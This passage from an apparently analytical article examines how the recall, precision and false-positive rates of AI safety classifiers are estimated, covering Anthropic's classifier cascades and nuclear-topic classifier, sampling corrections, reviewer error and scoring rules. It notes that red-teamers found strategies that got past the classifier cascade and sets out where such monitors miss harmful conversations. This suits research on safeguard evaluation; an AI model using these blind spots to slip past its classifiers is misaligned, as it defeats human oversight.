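In the first cascade, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute per request as the second stage, but it runs on all traffic, while the second stage runs on a tenth of it. The small classifier therefore accounts for 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10), or about 77%, of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe removes most of that compute. Some of the savings in the table come from an updated second-stage classifier, which by itself already used a third as much compute as the older exchange classifier.

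Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe-based cascade in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system classified live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. Of every million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the full system would refuse 500, or about 0.9% of those sent. The corresponding share for the earlier cascade is 0.36%.

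Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% from the first study. The drop from the updated original design, at 0.073%, is about 32%, and the cascade with a small classifier had refused fewer queries still. The 0.05% is also the share of all queries refused, not only harmless ones. If 0.01% of queries were harmful and the system caught 80% of them, 80 of the 500 refusals per million queries would be correct, and the false-positive rate would be 0.042%. Neither publication gives the number of correct refusals, so the system's precision is unknown.

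The second stage's final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the larger classifier. On stored red-teaming conversations, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than another text classifier's scores did, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. But the researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same conversations they used to compare the pairs, which probably makes all of the combinations look better than they are.

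Production traffic does not provide a recall figure either, and the red-teaming results measure something different. In about 198,000 attempts against the probe-based cascade, red-teamers found one strategy that obtained detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions. They had found five such strategies in 569,000 attempts against the earlier cascade. At that rate, the chance of finding one or none in 198,000 attempts would be about 48%, so these counts do not establish that the newer system is more robust.

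### The nuclear-topic classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). After a year of testing Claude, the agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic then generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, because the agency could not share classified information and the company did not want to share users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300.

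In this test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and had an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The 3.8% of verdicts that were wrong must therefore all be misses, which make up 5.2% of the harmful prompts. This means about 73% of the 300 test prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3.6%, even on harmless prompts exactly like those in the test.

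Anthropic then ran the classifier on what *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) describes as a limited amount of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier raised false alarms on some conversations that were only about those events. A second review, called hierarchical summarization, examined several flagged conversations together and correctly identified them as discussions of current events.

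The second review covered groups of similar conversations, and several conversations about the same events are easier to recognise as news than one alone. But it covered only what the classifier flagged, so it could correct false alarms but not misses. As evidence that the classifier finds real problems, Anthropic reports that it caught test prompts from red-teamers at the company who did not know it was running. This was a fair surprise test, but the prompts were deliberately worrying, and Anthropic does not report how many the classifier missed. The company also says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but does not publish its recall, false-positive rate or precision on that traffic.

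News can change the second stage's base rate even if nobody adjusts the first stage. Suppose the first stage normally flags 100 conversations a week, 10 of them harmful, and news of a crisis adds 900 harmless ones. The base rate among flagged conversations falls from 10% to 1%. The second stage must also recognise a kind of harmless conversation that may have been rare in its tests.

### Moving the first-stage threshold

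A company that wants higher recall can lower the first-stage threshold so that more conversations reach the second stage. The additional conversations look less suspicious than those already passed on, so they change both the second stage's base rate and its error rates.

In the running example, suppose the company replaces the topic detector with a first stage that scores each conversation, and that at one threshold this stage sends exactly the conversations in S to the second stage. The second-stage classifier and its threshold stay the same. The figures for the strict and lenient thresholds are invented but consistent with the earlier totals.

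| First-stage threshold | Harmful passed on | Harmless passed on | Second-stage base rate | Second-stage recall | Second-stage false-positive rate | End-to-end recall | False flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 40 | 500 | 7.4% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 300 |
| Passes on S | 80 | 5,000 | 1.57% | 80% | 40% | 64% | 2,000 |
| Lenient | 95 | 50,000 | 0.19% | 80% | 7.6% | 76% | 3,800 |
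| Passes on everything | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 80% | 1% | 80% | 9,999 |

Moving from S to the lenient threshold adds 15 harmful conversations and 45,000 harmless ones. The second stage flags 12 of those harmful conversations and 1,800 of those harmless ones. End-to-end recall rises from 64% to 76%, but precision falls from 3.1% to 2.0%. The second stage also reads about ten times as much.

An evaluator who kept using the rates measured in S would predict 20,000 false flags (40% of 50,000). That is impossible, because the classifier flags only 9,999 harmless conversations in all traffic. The evaluator has to measure the second stage's error rates again on the conversations that stage now receives.

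A threshold set on one population can also produce a different refusal rate on another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set both their updated original design and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On production traffic, the updated original design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

If a company runs both stages on a random sample of all traffic and stores both scores for each conversation, it can calculate the second stage's false-positive rate for any first-stage threshold without running either model again. Recall is harder to recalculate because a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about ten harmful ones, and the company would have to identify them without relying on either stage.

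## Estimating how many harmful cases were missed

A company that reads only the conversations its classifier flags can't tell how many harmful ones the classifier missed. In the running example, reviewers read 10,079 flagged conversations and find 80 harmful ones. They would find the same 80 whether the classifier missed 20 others, which would make recall 80%, or 1,920, which would make it 4%. To estimate recall, the company has to review some unflagged conversations too, and what it can conclude depends on how it chooses them.

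### Verification bias

Doctors often confirm a positive test result with a definitive examination but leave negative results unchecked. A study of only the examined patients then omits many ill patients whom the test missed and many healthy patients who correctly tested negative. Kohn and colleagues explain that this partial verification bias makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. One of their examples is headache as a sign of a stroke caused by bleeding. In the 1980s, doctors did not scan every patient with sudden neurological symptoms, and a headache often prompted the scan. Among scanned patients, headache therefore seemed more common in both bleeding strokes and other strokes than it really was.

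The same bias appears if the company reads every flagged conversation and a random tenth of the rest, then pools everything it has read. The 98,992 unflagged conversations in that tenth contain two misses on average. The pool then has 82 harmful conversations, of which the classifier flagged 80, so the company reports a recall of 97.6%. It also reports a false-positive rate of 9.2% instead of 1%, because the reviewers read every false alarm but only a tenth of the harmless conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

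A company might instead read the flagged conversations and wait for complaints about the others. Kohn and colleagues call the medical version of this problem differential verification bias. Patients who test positive are examined immediately, while those who test negative only get follow-up. If the disease sometimes clears up by itself, doctors using follow-up will count some ill patients as healthy, which raises both the measured sensitivity and specificity. A dangerous request that led to no harm would likewise produce no complaint, so the company would count it as harmless.

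### The Begg–Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for partial verification bias in 1983. It estimates the share of harmful cases separately for each verdict, and then scales each share up to all the cases that received that verdict:

recall = (flagged cases × precision) ÷ (flagged cases × precision + unflagged cases × residual risk)

The reviewers found two misses in 98,992 unflagged conversations. At that rate, all 989,921 would contain about 20 misses, so recall is about 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%.

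The correction assumes that, among cases with the same verdict, harmful and harmless cases are equally likely to be reviewed. Random selection guarantees this, but the assumption fails if reviewers choose cases that look suspicious. Suppose they read all 3,016 unflagged conversations in the suspicious set S and none outside it, and find 16 misses, a rate of 0.53%. Applying that rate to all 989,921 unflagged conversations gives an estimate of about 5,250 misses and a recall of 1.5%, which is too low. The corrected recall would instead be too high if reviewers skipped conversations in languages they could not read and harm was more common in those.

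A company can weaken the assumption by correcting separately for each combination of verdict and topic. The chance of review may then depend on the topic, as long as it does not depend on harm among conversations that share both verdict and topic. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes*, state this condition for medical records, where researchers use an easily checked sign, such as a keyword, to choose which records a clinician reads. But the company in the example has read none of the 986,905 unflagged conversations outside S, so it has no rate of harm to scale up for them.

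### Sampling each part of the traffic

The remedy is to divide the traffic into parts, called strata, and to read a random sample from every one. Each conversation read then stands for a known number of others. This number is its sampling weight, the size of the stratum divided by the size of the sample from it. The estimate is:

estimated misses = sum over all strata of (sampling weight × misses found)

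Sampling a suspicious stratum more heavily finds more harmful cases for the same amount of review. Tan and Heagerty give the example of a condition that affects 10% of patients and a keyword with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%. If clinicians read 250 records with the keyword and 250 without it, they can expect to find 134 cases, compared with about 50 in a random sample of 500. Because the condition appears in 27% of the records read, estimating the rate among all patients requires applying the sampling weights.

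The difference is much larger for the company. A random sample of 3,016 unflagged conversations contains 0.06 misses on average, while the 3,016 in S contain 16. Reading every conversation in S gives each a weight of 1, so that stratum has no sampling error.

The company then draws a random sample of 3,000 conversations from the 986,905 unflagged ones outside S. Only four of the 986,905 are harmful, so there is a 99% chance that the sample contains none of them. If it contains none, the harmful rate outside S could still be up to about 3 in 3,000 at 95% confidence, which would mean 987 misses. Recall could then be anywhere from 80 ÷ (80 + 16 + 987), or about 7%, to 80 ÷ 96, or 83%.

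If the sample includes one of the four, that conversation has a weight of 329, so the company would estimate 16 + 329 = 345 misses and a recall of 19%. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average 20 misses, which is correct, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. But almost every estimate would be either slightly too low or far too high.

To show that recall is at least 50%, the company would have to rule out more than 64 misses outside S. That would take a sample of about 46,000 conversations with no misses in it. Because there are four real misses, a sample of that size would have only about an 83% chance of containing none of them.

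The advantage of S for finding misses does not extend to estimating their number. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. With the true rates in the example, about 90% of the labels would go to the unflagged conversations outside S, which contain only four of the 20 misses. A company does not know the true rates in advance, so it has to approximate this allocation using a small pilot sample.

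### Strata from a score

Two strata give only a crude division. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, use a trained model's score to create more strata. The Digital Services Act, a European law, requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead of overall accuracy.

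Their test data are 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% are toxic. A filter that removes any comment containing one of ten keywords is right about nearly 95% of the comments, but its recall is only 33%. To estimate that recall, they have to find out how many of the remaining comments are toxic. The true share is 4.1%, and they aim to estimate it to within a fifth of its value. By the usual formula, a random sample would need about 2,250 labels. Their best stratified designs save up to half the labels.

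These designs sort the comments by a language model's toxicity score, split them into equal-sized groups, and use a pilot sample to decide how many more comments to label in each group. A poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people supply every label. Wei and colleagues also add one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless comment to each pilot sample. Without them, a group whose pilot sample contained no toxic comments would seem to need no further labels, a serious mistake when misses are rare.

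Only one in 49,500 of the company's unflagged conversations is harmful, so it would have to read a random sample of about 820,000 to estimate that rate to within a fifth. Halving that number would not be enough. The company needs a score that concentrates the missed harmful conversations far more strongly among the high-scoring ones, and even a good score leaves uncertainty about the low-scoring conversations.

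### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea by giving each conversation its own chance of selection, usually higher for more suspicious ones. A harmful conversation with selection probability *π* adds 1/*π* to the estimate if the company selects it and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is *π* × 1/*π* = 1, so each missed harmful conversation counts once on average, whatever its selection probability.

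This fails if *π* is zero for some conversations, because no weight can make up for a conversation that the company can never draw. Leaving such conversations out can only make recall look too high. The company also has to record each probability before it draws the sample, which it cannot do if reviewers pick conversations on a hunch.

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, relax this rule. They use fewer than 300 labels to estimate the F-score, which combines precision and recall, of image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. Their algorithm alternates between using the labels collected so far to estimate how likely an image with a given score is to belong to the category, and using those estimates to choose which images to label next. On two large image collections, it matched the estimates of competing methods with up to ten times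 fewer labels.

Their theory requires every image to have a non-zero chance of being drawn, but in practice the algorithm draws only from the highest-scoring ones. The range grows each round, and in round *i* it covers 3(*i* + 1) times as many images as the classifier flagged. With the company's 10,079 flags, the fifth round would draw from the top 181,422 conversations and give the other 818,578 no chance. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may undersample missed cases, and report that the gain in precision far outweighs the slight bias. That is a reasonable choice for comparing image classifiers, but a poor one for a company worried mainly about harmful conversations that its classifier scores very low.

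A very small chance of selection is allowed, but it makes the estimate unstable. Suppose a score that takes little compute places three of the four misses outside S among the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations there. The company reads 2,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 976,905, so each miss it finds has a weight of 5 in the high-scoring group and 977 in the remainder. Because the company moved most of its reading to the high-scoring group, even if the 1,000 contain no misses, the remainder could still hold about 2,900, three times the earlier limit of 987.

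### Stratified importance sampling

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two designs. They divide a batch of predictions into strata and allocate labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, they favour cases that a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, marks as likely errors. They then weight the labelled cases to correct for the uneven selection.

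The experiments used six datasets and repeated each sampling design 250 to 1,000 times to measure its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. The table gives each design's efficiency relative to a simple random sample with the same number of labels. An efficiency of 9 means that a simple random sample would need about nine times as many labels to achieve the same error.

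| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (smaller set) | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
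| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The largest gains came on the two datasets with the rarest errors. On MNIST, most of the gain came from importance sampling alone, which had an efficiency of 7.84. The combined design reached 8.97, but the difference could be due to chance. An adaptive version of importance sampling, which updates its probabilities as labels arrive, did better still, at 10.31. The combined design is most useful as a safeguard in case importance sampling performs poorly. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was no better than random sampling, and adding strata raised the efficiency to 1.65.

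Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also prove when the combined design beats each of its parts. The conditions depend on how much the errors vary within each stratum, so a company cannot check them before it has labels.

These experiments estimated the overall error rate, which helps little in estimating recall. The company's classifier makes 10,019 errors, of which 9,999 are false alarms, so even an excellent estimate of its 1.0% error rate would provide almost no information about the 20 misses. The method also works if the company counts only misses as errors, but these are about 200 times rarer than the rarest errors in the experiments. The choice of score also matters more for misses. A classifier's uncertainty is a good guide to borderline mistakes, but a harmful conversation that it confidently labels harmless is unlikely to be selected and has a large weight if it is.

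### When reviewers mislabel cases

All of these estimates assume that reviewers label every conversation correctly. Suppose instead that they recognise every harmful conversation but mislabel 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful. If they read all 986,905 unflagged conversations outside S, they would find the four missed harmful conversations and also report about 987 harmless ones as harmful.

Reading only a sample does not help. In 3,000 harmless conversations, the reviewers would wrongly label three as harmful on average, and each would count as 329 misses. Including the reviewers' mistakes on flagged conversations and in S, the company would expect to report about 90 harmful conversations caught and 1,010 missed, so a classifier with a recall of 80% would appear to have a recall of about 8%.

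The easiest defence is to check every apparent miss again, since there are only a few. A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes at the same rate would reduce the 987 imaginary misses to about one. But reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent, because the same ambiguous case, such as a novelist's question about poison, can mislead both.

Reviewers can also fail to recognise harm. If they overlook a fifth of the harmful conversations, flagged and unflagged alike, the estimate of recall stays the same because both counts shrink in proportion. If they recognise all 80 flagged conversations but only half of the 20 that the classifier missed, recall appears to be 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, instead of 80%. Kohn and colleagues describe the same pattern for imperfect gold standards, which make a test look better than it is if they share its errors, and worse if their errors are independent of the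 test's.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows how often its reviewers err, it can try to subtract their mistakes. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978. Let *r* be the reviewers' recall and *f* their false-positive rate. The share of cases that they call harmful is then a mixture of correct and mistaken labels:

apparent rate = true rate × *r* + (1 − true rate) × *f*

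Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

When *f* is 0.1% and *r* is 100%, the apparent rate outside S is about 0.1004%. The correction gives 0.0004%, or four misses, which is the true number.

This result is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the reviewers' assumed false-positive rate changes it greatly. If the company believes the rate is 0.10% but it is really 0.11%, the corrected estimate is about 103 misses instead of four. If the real rate is 0.09%, the estimate is about −95. To measure the rate to within 0.01 of a percentage point, the company would have to test the reviewers on about 384,000 conversations that it already knew to be harmless.

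Sampling also adds error. In a sample of 3,000 conversations, the company expects reviewers to call three harmful by mistake, so it subtracts three from their count. But there is about a 42% chance that the reviewers call two or fewer conversations harmful, which makes the estimated number of misses negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which hides how uncertain the estimate is. The correction works much better for common events. If the true rate were 10%, an error of 0.01 percentage points in *f* would hardly matter.

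### OpenAI's estimates of sensitive conversations

Published rates of rare behaviour can contain the same errors. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its estimate for signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%, as mentioned earlier. These rates equal 1,500 and 700 people per million weekly users, but the groups can overlap, so adding the figures could count some people twice.

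OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures because these conversations are so rare. It also warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods and users change. It says it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

The Rogan–Gladen formula shows how much those false positives could affect the estimates. OpenAI's post does not report error rates, so this example assumes that the published figures are raw counts of flagged users and that the system detects 80% of users who show real signs.

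| Assumed false-positive rate among users | True share, if 0.15% were flagged | True share, if 0.07% were flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.188% | 0.088% |
| 0.03% | 0.150% | 0.050% |
| 0.05% | 0.125% | 0.025% |
| 0.07% | 0.100% | 0 |

A false-positive rate of 0.05% would account for most of OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania but only a third of its estimate for suicide. The true shares could also be higher than these estimates. If the system made no false positives but detected only 40% of the users with real signs, the true shares would be 0.175% for psychosis and mania and 0.375% for suicide.

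A user who sends many messages gives the system many chances to make a mistake. If each user sends 50 messages a week and the mistakes are independent, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 messages, which few human reviewers could match, is enough to flag 0.05% of harmless users each week.

Deciding who counts as a real case is also hard. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. Looking for signs of illness in users is a different task, but both require judgement about ambiguous conversations. The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude. They show that such conversations are a small share of traffic, but they are too uncertain to use as the denominator for calculating recall precisely.

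### Misses among the cases people have reviewed

A company can also miss harmful conversations that the classifier flags, if reviewers wrongly dismiss them. Suppose reviewers dismiss 20 of the 80 harmful conversations that were flagged. The company has now caught 60 of the 100, a recall of 60%. If it looks for misses only among the unflagged conversations, it can find only the 20 there and will report a recall of 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. A larger sample of unflagged conversations would not correct the figure, because the other 20 misses are among the flagged conversations that reviewers dismissed.

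The Redgrave study found that, in legal review, an elusion test misses relevant documents that a reviewer has read and rejected. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the elusion test with a stratified test in an Irish lawsuit over the failure of an insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten broad topics, using a commercial tool and a rival called CAL. They stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in each of three consecutive batches of 200.

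The researchers checked the commercial tool's results in two ways. For the elusion test, the original barristers read a random sample of unread documents, and an independent reviewer later read the same sample. For the stratified test, an independent reviewer read documents from eleven groups without knowing the earlier decisions. The groups covered documents the barristers had accepted with either tool, those they had rejected, and those neither tool had brought up. The lawsuit settled before the researchers could finish four of the topics.

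| Topic | Recall, stratified test | Recall, elusion test by original barristers | Recall, elusion test by independent reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original barristers' elusion test gave a higher recall than the stratified test for five of the six topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points. O'Halloran and colleagues give two reasons: the elusion test assumes that the barristers judged every document they read correctly, and the people who read its sample often know that it is not supposed to contain anything relevant, so they may overlook relevant documents.

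Topic 1 supports their first reason. The barristers found about 13,200 relevant documents with the commercial tool, so a recall of 94% implies a total of about 14,000. But with CAL they marked about 19,300 as relevant. The independent reviewer's elusion test also gave 94%, which suggests that the barristers had read and rejected most of the missing documents.

The problem in Topic 9 looks more like a disagreement about labels. The same sample gave a recall of 91% with the barristers' labels and 40% with the independent reviewer's. If the sample was the usual size, about 2,400 documents, each document represented about 69 others, and a disagreement over roughly 22 documents was enough to cause the whole gap.

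The exact figures call for caution, partly because two of the researchers developed CAL and the team wanted to convince the court that it would not produce worse results than the commercial tool. The stratified test also took 400 documents from most groups regardless of their size, but the printed formula for recall does not include sampling weights. If the researchers left the weights out, the stratified percentages could be too high or too low. The argument that an elusion test cannot detect reviewers' mistakes does not depend on these percentages.

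It helps to state whether an estimate of recall describes the classifier alone or the whole process, including human review. In the example, the classifier has a recall of 80%, but the whole process has a recall of 60% because reviewers dismiss 20 of the classifier's correct flags. *Defining Effectiveness in One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review* (Lewis, Gray and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the confusion in legal review to conflicting assumptions about what counts as the system's prediction. These assumptions have led to many different formulas for recall, some of which can give logically impossible results.

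### The Insulin Pricing order

In April 2025, a federal court in New Jersey ruled on which documents a validation sample should cover. The defendant, Express Scripts, planned to exclude documents that had gone through quality control, but the plaintiffs wanted it to sample from all the documents in the process. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh sided with the plaintiffs on this point and ordered Express Scripts to sample from the full set. She was concerned that excluding those documents could make the recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable" (eDiscovery Today, *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court*, 2025).

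She told Express Scripts to follow the method from an earlier case about the price of broiler chickens. According to ACEDS, that method samples 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody read. The first two samples give it an advantage over the elusion test because they can reveal both kinds of mistake by reviewers. The 2,000 unread documents are too few to measure a very low rate.

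Judge Singh based the order on the limited evidence before her and did not ban elusion tests in general. She said she was reluctant to impose one side's methods on the other, and she accepted Express Scripts' commitment to aim for a recall of at least 70%. She also thought it was too early to make the company disclose which stratum each sampled document came from. Without that information, the plaintiffs could read the relevant documents from the sample but could not apply the weights needed to recalculate recall.

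The two sides in litigation involving Zelis told the court in July 2026 that they had submitted competing protocols and still disagreed about how to validate the software's results (*Joint Status Report*, 2026).

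## Scoring probability verdicts against a conditional base rate

Many classifiers output a probability of harm, which a company turns into a verdict by flagging every conversation above some threshold. This discards information. A conversation with a 0.5% chance of harm and one with a 0.001% chance may both go unflagged, although the first is 500 times as likely to be harmful. A scoring rule grades the probability itself, giving each forecast a penalty that depends on whether the conversation was harmful.

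### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with harmful counted as 1 and harmless as 0. If the forecast probability of harm is 2%, the penalty is 0.98², or 0.96, when the conversation is harmful and 0.02², or 0.0004, when it is harmless. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome. For the same forecast, the penalty is 3.91 when the conversation is harmful and 0.02 when it is harmless. An evaluator averages either score over all the conversations, and a lower average is better.

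The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a forecaster lowers the probability for a harmful conversation from 1% to 0.01%, the Brier penalty rises from 0.980 to 0.9998, but the logarithmic penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite if a harmful conversation was given a probability of zero.

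Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*. The expected Brier penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is also lowest when *q* equals *p*.

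The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected difference is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), so whenever *p* is below one half, the best forecast is zero. An evaluator who used this rule for rare events would reward forecasters for calling every such case harmless, even if they knew the true probability of harm.

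### How the reference forecast decides the result

When harm is rare, nearly every forecaster has a tiny average penalty, so the average means little by itself. A skill score compares it with the penalty of a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's penalty ÷ reference penalty)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the reference. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide for meteorologists, says the reference is generally an unskilled forecast such as random chance or climatology.

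In the running example of a million conversations, the suspicious set S holds 5,080, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose one forecaster knows only the overall base rate and says 0.01% every time. Another sees whether each conversation is in S and states the conditional base rate, which is 1.57% inside S and 0.002% outside. Their total logarithmic penalties are:

| Conversations | Number | Penalty each, overall base rate | Total | Penalty each, conditional base rate | Total |
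|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful, in S | 80 | 9.21 | 736.8 | 4.15 | 332.1 |
| Harmless, in S | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0159 | 79.4 |
| Harmful, outside S | 20 | 9.21 | 184.2 | 10.81 | 216.3 |
| Harmless, outside S | 994,900 | 0.0001 | 99.5 | 0.00002 | 20.0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 1,021 | | 648 |

The second forecaster reads only the topic and gives that topic's conditional base rate as its forecast. Its skill is 1 − 648/1,021, or about 37%, when measured against the overall base rate, but zero when measured against the conditional base rates.

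The same comparison is useful for the classifier, which gives only verdicts. An evaluator can use its precision, 0.79%, as the forecast for a flagged conversation and its residual risk, 0.002%, as the forecast for an unflagged one. A reviewer who also knows the topic can use the separate figures for conversations inside and outside S.

| Information used | Total penalty | Skill against the overall base rate | Skill against the conditional base rates |
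|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,021 | 0% | −58% |
| Verdict only | 703 | 31% | −8% |
| Topic only | 648 | 37% | 0% |
| Topic and verdict | 554 | 46% | 14% |

An evaluator could correctly report that the classifier's verdicts improve on the base rate by 31%, or that they are 8% worse than the topic alone. For a reviewer who can already see the topic, the relevant figure is the 14% improvement from adding the verdict. These percentages are slightly optimistic because the forecasts are scored on the same conversations they were derived from. A real evaluation should derive the forecasts from separate data.

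Under the Brier score, knowing the topic lowers the total penalty only from 99.99 to 98.74, a skill of about 1%, because raising the forecast for a harmful conversation from 0.01% to 1.57% leaves its squared error close to 1. A forecaster who always said zero would score 100, almost the same as one who knew the base rate. The logarithmic score separates these forecasters much better, but one wrong label can distort it. If a reviewer mistakenly marks a conversation as harmful when the forecast was one in a billion, that conversation alone adds 20.7 to the total.

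### Two islands with different climates

Meteorologists have run into the problem of the wrong reference forecast when combining results from many places. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands whose weather is unpredictable, so the best possible forecast for each island is its own long-run climate. Daily maximum temperatures vary randomly around a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and drew the forecasts at random from each island's climate, so the forecasts were unrelated to the actual weather.

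They then pooled the islands and calculated skill in the usual way. Skill was zero when the climates were the same and rose steadily as α increased. When α is 1, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% of days on the cold one. Forecasting these frequencies gives an average Brier score of 0.133, while forecasting the pooled frequency of 50% on both islands gives 0.25. The islanders therefore appear to have a skill of 47%, although they know only which island they live on.

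AUROC rose in the same way. In the running example, the forecaster who knows only the topic has an AUROC of 0.90 over all traffic, but 0.5 (chance level) both inside and outside S.

Pooling can also give one place far more weight than another. In another simulation, the forecasts were useless on one island and closely matched the weather on the other, where the event was about eleven times as common. Hamill and Juras measured skill with the equitable threat score, which counts correct warnings beyond those expected by chance and ignores correct forecasts of no event. The first island scored about zero and the second scored 0.53. The pooled score was 0.50 because more than 98% of the correct warnings came from the second island.

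The effect is also large in real forecasts. Forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day for the United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003 had a pooled score of 0.415. When Hamill and Juras grouped locations into six classes by how often such rain fell, the average score was about 0.28. Most individual locations scored well below the pooled score.

They recommend calculating skill separately for places with similar climates. For evaluators who need a single number, they suggest two alternatives for the Brier score. The first replaces the pooled reference with the separate climates. Applied to the logarithmic score in the running example, it gives the 14% in the table. The second calculates skill in each group and averages the results by group size. In the example, knowing the verdict improves on the conditional base rate by 6% inside S and 28% outside it. Because 99.5% of conversations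 are outside S, the average is 28%, which is about twice the first result and barely reflects skill on the suspicious conversations. The company would do better to report the 6% and the 28% separately.

Hamill and Juras concede that small groups give unreliable scores. They also advise evaluators to check that a measure gives a forecast of pure climatology a score of zero before using it. A company can run this check on its own evaluation by scoring a forecaster who knows only the topic.

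### The forecaster's dilemma

Even when disasters are the cases that matter, scoring forecasts only when one occurred rewards people who always predict disaster, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. When harm has occurred, the logarithmic penalty is −ln *q*, which falls to zero as the forecast *q* rises to 100%. In the running example, someone who gave every conversation a 99% chance of harm would have a penalty of only 0.01 on each harmful one. Over all traffic, the same forecasts would have a total penalty of about 4.6 million, compared with 1,021 for forecasting the overall base rate every time.

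The main simulation by Lerch and colleagues concerns a quantity, such as a temperature, that is the sum of a predictable signal and unpredictable noise. The noise accounts for two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the signal, the unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and the extremist knows the signal but always adds 2.5 to it. The researchers scored 10,000 forecasts from each, then only those where the outcome was in the highest 5%.

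| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all | Mean squared error, top 5% | Logarithmic score, all | Logarithmic score, top 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

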